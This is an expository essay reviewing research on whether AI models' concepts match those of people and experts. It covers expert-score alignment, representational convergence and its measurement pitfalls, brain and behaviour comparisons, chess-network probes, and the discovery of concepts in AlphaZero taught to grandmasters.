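One response to disagreement is to match a model to a single expert. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six criteria, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin, Hirota and colleagues compared the experts' scores with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. This comparison tests whether the model's scores match an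 expert's, but it doesn't test whether the model represents proposals as the expert does.

Without any examples from the experts, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2%. Lin and colleagues then tried putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on the expert's scores, and making a few targeted changes to its weights. Even with the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%.

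The experts also wrote down the standards they used for scoring, but adding these to the information used for editing lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment is tacit, meaning that they cannot easily put it into words. The experts may also have been rationalising, since they described their standards after scoring the proposals. Or the editing method may be bad at using written standards.

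Experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved up or down by one point. The sample may have been very small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%. But if the figure holds more generally, an expert's earlier scores would predict their later ones about as well as the fitted models predicted the original scores, and the models' low accuracy would be partly because experts' scores are inconsistent.

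The model gave the same score as the experts most often on technical validity (36%, averaged over the experts and different amounts of editing) and least often on innovativeness (4%). Lin and colleagues think this is because innovativeness depends more on outside knowledge and personal values. That may be part of the reason, but 4% is so low that the model probably also used the scale differently. If it consistently gave higher or lower scores than the experts, it could rank the proposals much as they did and still almost never give the same score.

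### Error, goals and values

Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement among experts often reflects legitimate differences in judgment. We can't tell from their data how much of it does, because experts can disagree for other reasons too. Some disagreement comes from error, as when an expert misreads a card, gets tired or misremembers a fact. If these errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, averaging the judgments removes much of the error. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so the average of 25 judgments has one fifth the typical error of a single judgment. Averaging doesn't remove errors that experts share, such as those they all learned from the same mistaken textbook.

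Experts may also disagree because they have different goals. The box elder is a kind of maple, so a taxonomist would put it with the Norway maple. A landscaper may keep the two apart because the box elder is a weed. Averaging their judgments would put the trees a moderate distance apart. Adding more experts would make that average more precise, but it would still be little use for tracing a disease of maples or choosing trees to plant on a street.

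Stating the purpose of the grouping would help more. When Medin and colleagues asked the two groups of anglers to sort fish by habitat, the groups' answers no longer differed reliably. A researcher could similarly collect separate judgments for each purpose and average only those made for the same purpose. Experts won't always agree even then, as the tree experts didn't when they all answered the same question about disease.

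People can also understand a question the same way, agree on the facts and still disagree because their values differ. The Menominee anglers, for example, were more accepting of someone with a large family who caught more fish than the law allows. An average of such opinions may be a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't estimate a correct answer that each person has slightly missed.

Disagreements about facts are often mixed with disagreements about values. About half of the Menominee experts disapproved of spearing walleyes in spring, when the fish spawn, because they thought it might harm the population. Those who speared walleyes replied that they took males and left the larger females. In state records for another Native American group, the Ojibwe, about 90% of speared walleyes were male, which supports part of that reply. Better data could show how much spearing harms the walleye population,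 but people could still disagree about how much harm is acceptable for the sake of food.

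## Do models move away from human concepts as they grow more capable?

Experts may organise a subject in different ways, but their habits change slowly. Developers replace a model within months, and the new version's groupings may be closer to people's or further from them. Researchers have made two well-known predictions about which will happen.

### Clearer, then alien

The first prediction comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of neural networks. He predicted how easily people would be able to understand models' concepts as the models became more capable. Evan Hubinger described Olah's view that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed that the description was fairly accurate.

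1. Very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, has one weight for each input.
2. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations.
3. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and more like people's. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.
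4. Beyond roughly human-level performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, would fall on this curve. Olah hadn't examined the program, but speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still learn them, though with more and more effort as models improved. He added that even ordinary image classifiers use features he hadn't anticipated, and that he had learned a lot from them about telling dogs apart. A dog breeder might have found those features less surprising.

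Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought the evidence for the third stage was weak. Researchers had judged the classifiers' concepts to be nearly human without knowing how the networks constructed them. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activated a unit, they often got something bizarre, which suggests they didn't really know what the unit represented. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. For example, neuroscientists can't read people's own concepts off the brain's wiring.

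### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the second prediction. It argues that capable networks are converging on a single representation, even when developers train them on different tasks and kinds of data, because all the data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows, and a network that accounts for enough of them ends up modelling the objects.

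Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to become more alike as the models grow more capable. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger ones, which narrows the options further.

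The researchers first compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each captioned picture, they listed the nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

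Even if models converge on one another, they may not converge on people. Two copies of the crossed model from the physics example would correlate perfectly with each other but at −0.5 with both novices and experts. Huh and colleagues expect brains to end up with representations similar to models' because both face the same world. But physics novices and physicists also face the same world, and they group problems differently. If physicists' groupings are closer to reality, a model that converges on reality will move away from novices. It could eventually move away from physicists too, if they have missed something. So both predictions could be true.

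It is also unclear how far models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pairwise similarities between items in one system with those in another, much as RSA does. When representations have many dimensions and the test has few items, even unrelated representations get a clearly positive score. Some models in this debate had eight times as many dimensions as there were test items.

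A second problem is that deeper models have more chances of a good match, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 60 layers each have 3,600.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set zero on the corrected scale at the raw score that only about 5% of shuffles would exceed. If that threshold is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

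After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 with model size to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They consider overall convergence an open question.

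The neighbour measure is also hard to interpret. Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that models shared far fewer neighbours when the test contained more items, and concluded that they agree only coarsely. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to keeping the neighbour list the same length as the collection grew. Among a thousand pictures, a beagle's ten nearest neighbours might be dogs of any breed, but among a million they might all be beagles. Two models could both group dogs together but differ in how they group beagles, as dog experts and novices might.

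Similarity scores that ignore chance or shared design can be badly misleading. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had only 0.612. The random models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity probably came from their similar architecture.

### Fit to ordinary human judgments

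*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison with people's behaviour. It tested 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers. The experiments test common-sense judgements, such as who is to blame for an accident or where a moving object will go.

For each experiment, Wu and colleagues computed R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. Among models whose size is public, larger ones fit people's answers better, with correlations between size and fit of about 0.75 to 0.8. After the researchers accounted for size, newer models had a clear advantage only on video.

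| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Estimated R² for people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The last column shows how well one half of the participants predicts the other half, adjusted for the smaller samples. The gap between models and people is therefore too large to be mostly noise. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. Their averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

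Wu and colleagues found no sign that models fit people badly because they are better at the tasks, at least in the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures. Gemini averaged 73% and people 79%, a difference that was not statistically reliable, and Gemini fitted people better where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This is good evidence against superhuman ability as the cause of these particular mismatches. But it can't test Olah's fourth stage, because Gemini wasn't clearly superhuman on these tasks. Most of the other tasks, such as judging blame, have no agreed right answer by which a model could be better than people.

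CogGym measures answers, so it doesn't show whether models reach them as people do. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) looks more closely at what words mean to people and models. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including space, causality, emotion and animacy (how strongly a word relates to living things).

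Hong and colleagues used RSA to compare how the ten dimensions related to one another in models' and people's ratings. The models they ranked as larger were closer to people overall, and the match improved with rank on every dimension except emotion and animacy. The researchers also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well the ratings explained the activity they shared. In that test, people's and models' ratings differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness.

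The differences fit the idea that people learn some meanings by living with others, which a model can't do from text. But most of the overall improvement may come from the gap between GPT-3.5 and the other four models, which all clearly beat it. The ranking also relies on outside estimates of the models' sizes, so the results are weak evidence about what happens as models grow.

### Conflicting evidence from brains

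Brain recordings give some of the strongest evidence on both sides. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that did better on standard tests matched the scans better, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models.

Shen and colleagues used CKA, so some of this trend may come from the models' widths. They also followed a few models through training and found that the match with brains improved before performance did. Width can't explain that result, because a model's width doesn't change during training.

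In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models and brain scans and concluded that larger and better models generally match brains more closely. But in one of those studies, Lin and co-workers (not the team that studied business proposals) compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Once they controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another reviewed study found that a model trained on 100 million words matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions.

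*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) found a clear trend in the opposite direction in vision. The researchers compared 43 image classifiers with recordings from two macaques looking at 3,200 pictures of animals, cars, faces and other objects. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in each representation that best separated the two. A picture's position along that direction measures how car-like or plane-like it is in that representation. They then tested whether the same cars were more plane-like than others in both the model's and the monkey's representations.

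The two monkeys correlated at about 0.57 with each other, while the classifiers averaged only 0.29 with the monkeys. The more accurate a classifier was on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, the less it matched the monkeys (r = −0.70). Training on larger sets of pictures did not improve the match.

This doesn't directly contradict Shen and colleagues, who studied people and compared whole representations. Qian and colleagues deliberately considered only what helped to separate two categories. A classifier's overall arrangement of pictures could become more brain-like while the cars that are hard for it to recognise still differ from those that are hard for the brain. Still, two monkeys, with about 100 neurons recorded from each, are a narrow basis for a claim about brains in general.

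### Human chess concepts in deeper layers

Chess allows a more direct test because it has named concepts that experts can label. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They looked for six concepts, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight.

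Lomasov and colleagues used 1,500 chess positions that experts had sorted by concept, and trained probes to recognise those concepts from the activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. In the early layers, the best probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the later layers represent it in an alien way.

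They then tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. The rules and strategic principles stay nearly the same, but memorised openings become useless. Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions; for knight outposts, the best method's score fell from 84% to 72%.

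Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their detailed results, though, the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points across concepts and methods, and the drop for control of the centre was only 4 points with the best method. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, which supports the idea that its knowledge is partly specific to familiar positions. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary chess, so some or all of the drop may come from probes relying on features that accompany a concept there but not in Chess960.

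The fall in accuracy by layer 15 also has more than one possible explanation. The network may have replaced human concepts with its own, or it may still encode them in a form the probes can't read, as when the Othello network encoded "mine or yours" instead of "black or white". Two of the three methods could find only concepts that lie along a direction. The third was more flexible but reached only 57–67% accuracy on ordinary chess, so its failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

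The network may also have used a concept and then discarded it, just as someone adding up a bill no longer needs the individual prices once they have the total. Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate in deeper layers, but their network was trained to output those classes. The chess network has to output how good a move is, not whether a knight has an outpost.

The early layers' success may also be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the network both the position and the move it had chosen. For a concept such as advancing the pawns on one side of the board, the move alone may reveal much of the answer. If so, the probes in the early layers could have been detecting surface features, and a grandmaster's understanding might differ from those features as much as layer 15 does.

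Costantino and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since features that mattered for their chess task became easier to read in networks with chess expertise. More importantly, Lomasov and colleagues compared the layers of a single network. The deeper layers are not a more capable version of the early ones, because the network needs all its layers to choose a move. To test whether concepts become less human as capability grows, researchers would have to probe weaker and stronger versions of the network. They could also change a suspected concept inside the network and check whether its moves change, which would help show whether the network uses the concept.

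### When the best fit is the wrong model

Researchers often adjust a model's representations before comparing them with people's, because a change of weights may be enough to make the two match, as it was for the toy network. But this adjustment can also make quite different models look alike.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million of the odd-one-out judgments that Hebart and colleagues collected. The fitting could stretch, rotate and mix all of a model's activations, which requires a million adjustable weights for a model with 1,000 activations.

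The researchers then used one fitted model to simulate the human participants, generating artificial answers that were about as inconsistent as real people's. They fitted all 20 original models to those answers and checked whether the model that had generated them fit best. They repeated this with each model in turn.

The method identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. That is better than the 5% expected from picking at random, but the errors favoured some models over others, so collecting more answers may not fix them. One cause was that fitting changed how the models arranged the pictures. Another was the number of dimensions the models effectively used after fitting.

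More capable models tend to be larger, so if one predicts people's responses better after flexible fitting, its original representation may be more human, or it may just have given the fitting procedure more features to use. Comparing models without fitting avoids this problem but penalises models that need only a simple reweighting to match people. A study that reports both results is more informative than one that reports either alone.

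### What the training rewards

Developers can make a model more capable in several ways, which probably affect its concepts differently. A language model first learns to imitate text that people wrote. It can better predict what beginners and physicists will each write about a spring if it represents the problem as each group does. Training a model to imitate therefore favors learning both groups' concepts, including the mistaken ones.

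In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, and only the result of the game counts. AlphaZero learned chess this way without human games, so it could develop human concepts only if they helped it win or arose as a by-product. Developers also reward language models for outcomes, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests, usually regardless of whether the model solved the problem as a person would. But a language model has already learned from human text, so it may keep many human concepts unless better ones replace them.

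These are arguments about incentives, and confirming them would require training similar models in all three ways. Some indirect evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who found that CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, were unusually similar to language models but became less so after further training on ImageNet categories. This extra training was for a narrower task, and it moved the models away from the structure they had learned from captions.

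Wu and colleagues suggest that rewards for checkable answers may explain why models have improved much faster at mathematics and coding than at matching people's common-sense judgments. That is plausible, but it would explain only slow progress towards people, not movement away from them. Evidence on other kinds of training is mixed. López-Cardona and colleagues cite one study in which training models to follow instructions improved their match with brains by 6% on average, and another that found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

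### Away from whom?

CogGym's human data, the odd-one-out judgments and the ratings of Mandarin words come mostly from people chosen without regard to expertise. That is reasonable for everyday objects and ordinary words, since almost everyone has the relevant experience. In a specialist subject, however, a model that matches such people less and less could be approaching experts' concepts or moving away from human concepts altogether.

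The physics example shows how completely the two can be confused. Suppose a model starts with the novices' groupings and gradually moves to either the experts' groupings or the crossed model's. Halfway, each distance is the average of its starting and final values. The table gives the model's correlation with each group at the start, halfway and at the end.

| The model moves towards | Correlation with novices | Correlation with experts |
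|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Crossed model | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1, −0.5 |

The correlations with novices are identical, so a researcher who had only novices' judgments could not tell the two paths apart.

Something similar may affect the results from macaques. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and a classifier can improve its score by learning to separate them. Unlike a dog breeder, a macaque has little reason to learn the difference between two breeds of terrier. Qian and colleagues did not test whether their more accurate classifiers had moved closer to human experts.

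Olah's turning point has the same ambiguity, because "human-level" could refer to a beginner or a world champion. A model that has just overtaken beginners might be moving away from their concepts while still approaching those of champions. Researchers would need to compare successive versions of the model with people at every skill level to see whether its concepts later move away from the champions' too. Chess suits this comparison because players have ratings and the best programs now beat all of them.

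## What did researchers find when they looked for new concepts in AlphaZero?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess far better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested successive versions of it for concepts that human players use. A second team, which included several of the same people, later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

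### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program combines a neural network with a search algorithm. For each position, the network gives a probability for each possible move, as a first guess at what to play. It also predicts the result of the game, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

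The search, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, uses the network to evaluate where the line leads, and updates its estimates of the moves along the way. Suppose the network gives a queen move a probability of 60% and a pawn move 10%. The search will look mostly at the queen move at first. If it finds that the opponent has a strong reply, it will spend more time on the pawn move and may choose that instead. McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move during training.

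The network starts with random weights, so its early games are close to random. Training then moves its first guesses about which move to play towards the probabilities from the search, and its predictions of each game's result towards the actual result. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps without using any human games.

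### Human concepts without human games

To find out whether human concepts arose anyway, McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them automatically. Some of the labels came from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely a side's pieces can move). The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer of the network and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

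Most probes did badly on the untrained network and on the raw input. Many improved quickly at around 32,000 training steps. Accuracy typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. So a network trained only to win can come to represent many human chess concepts.

AlphaZero also acquired human concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from a weighted combination of these concepts. Material, the total value of the pieces, mattered early. King safety, mobility and threats did not gain substantial weight until about 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

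Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps misjudged material, and it lost all 100 of its games against the version trained for 32,000 steps. In his view, the later versions improved mainly at judging attacks on the king.

Some concepts became harder to find later in training. The probe for threats at first matched Stockfish's formula more closely as AlphaZero improved, then less closely. Material also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. This pattern resembles Olah's prediction that concepts become clearer and then alien. However, AlphaZero may have been moving away from Stockfish's formula and towards a grandmaster's judgment, since the formula is only a programmer's approximation of what players mean by a threat. McGrath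 and colleagues had no grandmasters' ratings of threats to compare AlphaZero with.

Another mismatch had a fairly mundane explanation. The researchers examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for this, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the rest. The network's representation probably differed from the formula because of this difference in how the two programs combine evaluation and search.

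AlphaZero's choice of openings also suggests that there is more than one way to play chess well. After the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening sequence, human experts consider two replies about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply a similar probability. A strong preference in one copy of AlphaZero may therefore not be a discovery about chess, and the same could be true of an unfamiliar concept.

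McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activations down into recurring patterns without using human labels. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some may have been human concepts that nobody had programmed a label for, and others may have been new.

### Finding a concept without a label

Training a probe requires labelled positions, and nobody can label positions for an unknown concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the 2023 preprint, used AlphaZero's choices instead of labels. In each position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play over others. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the selected line than along the rejected ones.

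Schut and colleagues first looked for positions in AlphaZero's games where advanced knowledge was likely to matter. They compared two late versions of the network that differed by 75 rating points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves.

For each position, they looked for a concept vector **v** by solving this problem:

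minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every step t

Here **z**⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a rejected line. The dot product measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖**v**‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. The researchers minimise it because they want a concept to contain nothing irrelevant, and minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, so the vector uses only a few of the network's activations.

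A toy network with three activations shows how this works.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 4, 5) | (2, 1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2) |

The first activation is higher for the chosen line at step 1 but higher for the rejected line at step 2. The second is the same for both lines at step 1. Only the third is higher for the chosen line at both steps. If the vector's dot product with the activations must be at least 1 higher for the chosen line at each step, the vector with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 0, ½), which uses only the third activation. A margin is necessary because the inequality as written allows a vector of zeros, which has the smallest possible norm.

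The actual problem has many more constraints, because Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily.

The method assumes that a concept lies along a direction in the network's activations and that a single concept explains a whole plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss concepts that don't fit these assumptions.

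### Can another network learn it?

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first removed the vectors they could not teach to another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

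This step removed 97.6% of the vectors. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes for the remaining vectors, students agreed with the final version as often as a network that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the prototypes, which suggests that the prototypes had something in common. However, the students who studied prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably how to play better in general rather than one specific concept.

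### Is it new to people?

Schut and colleagues then tried to measure novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the raw positions were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters. The researchers took the higher ranks in the activations as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games do not, and they searched these two layers for them.

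The difference in layer 19 is only about 5%, and an extra direction isn't necessarily a useful concept. The network also learned from its own games, so it may simply make finer distinctions among the kinds of position in those games.

To decide whether a particular concept was new, the researchers checked how well they could rebuild its vector from the directions found in each set of games. If h₁ to hₖ are directions from the human games and a₁ to aₖ are directions from AlphaZero's games, then

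novelty = smallest error(**v**, β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ) − smallest error(**v**, γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)

The error is the distance between the weighted sum and **v**, and linear regression finds the weights β and γ that minimize this distance. Suppose **v** is (3, 4), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). The best human reconstruction is (3, 0), which is 4 away from **v**. The best AlphaZero reconstruction is (0, 4), which is 3 away. The novelty score is positive, so the concept counts as new.

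Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

The novelty filter requires only that AlphaZero's games reconstruct a concept better than human games do, even if the difference is slight. The researchers found the concept vectors in positions from AlphaZero's games, which may have given those games an advantage.

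More fundamentally, the human side of the comparison consists of AlphaZero's activations for positions that grandmasters reached, not a human representation. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is risky against a human opponent or takes too long to calculate. The score can therefore show that an idea is less typical of human games, but not that no human expert understands it.

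### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each one a different set of three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

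| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on the concept of provoking a weakness and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight. Black pushed a pawn to drive the bishop away, and it retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

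Black's pawn is now one square further forward and the black king is less secure, although AlphaZero seems to have wasted a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called one of the key ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description is that small tactical threats serve a long-term plan, often to improve the placement of the pieces.

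After teaching, the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that the later puzzles may sometimes have been harder, that some concepts may be difficult to teach, or that a grandmaster may have overthought the answer. Each concept had at most four puzzles before teaching and four after, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes its result by at least 25 percentage points.

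### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. If eight of the 13 results improved, two got worse and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That could still be statistically significant, but the results are not fully independent because they come from only four people.

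Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, but with so few, the later set could have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they might have noticed that the answer is often a quiet, surprising move and started looking for one. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway.

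A control group could have settled much of this. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions and then taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with their student networks, but not with people. A proper control group may have been impractical because there are very few world champions. But the grandmasters could still have solved some final puzzles for concepts they had not studied. If they had improved just as much on those, the particular concepts would not have mattered.

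Scoring answers by agreement with AlphaZero also leaves some doubt. A position can have two good moves, and the Ruy Lopez results show that two copies of AlphaZero can strongly prefer different ones. A grandmaster who found a good move that AlphaZero didn't choose would have been marked wrong. A higher score shows that the grandmasters had become better at predicting AlphaZero, which is probably a good guide to stronger play but doesn't guarantee it.

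Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right. It provides some evidence that top players can learn from examples a machine has selected, but little evidence of how much of what they learned was specific to the concepts.

Outsiders can't easily check the results because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and adds checks for spurious correlations. Lomasov and colleagues note that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. Testing the concepts in Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, would help show whether they are general principles or depend on familiar patterns.

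### New concepts or new weights?

Chess players already know every idea in the bishop plan, which involves provoking a pawn move, weakening a king and sacrificing a queen. AlphaZero combined these ideas in a position where a world champion didn't think to apply them.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in what they consider relevant to a position. In another example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at an exposed black king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers observe that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

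On this reading, AlphaZero has much the same features as a grandmaster but weights them differently, as the toy network did with its lizard. That would be a difference in representation that people could learn from, but it would not require a concept that no human has.

The combination may instead be a concept itself. Most concepts are built from older ones. "Conservation of energy" combines ideas about motion, height and springs, and physicists still find it useful to treat it as a unit. If "provoke a weakness now so that a sacrifice works later" recurs in many positions and helps a player who knows it, it meets the definition of a reusable unit of knowledge. The student networks give some evidence that the prototypes share something reusable. But the researchers had trouble saying what the two puzzles have in common, so it is harder to be confident that people learned the same unit.

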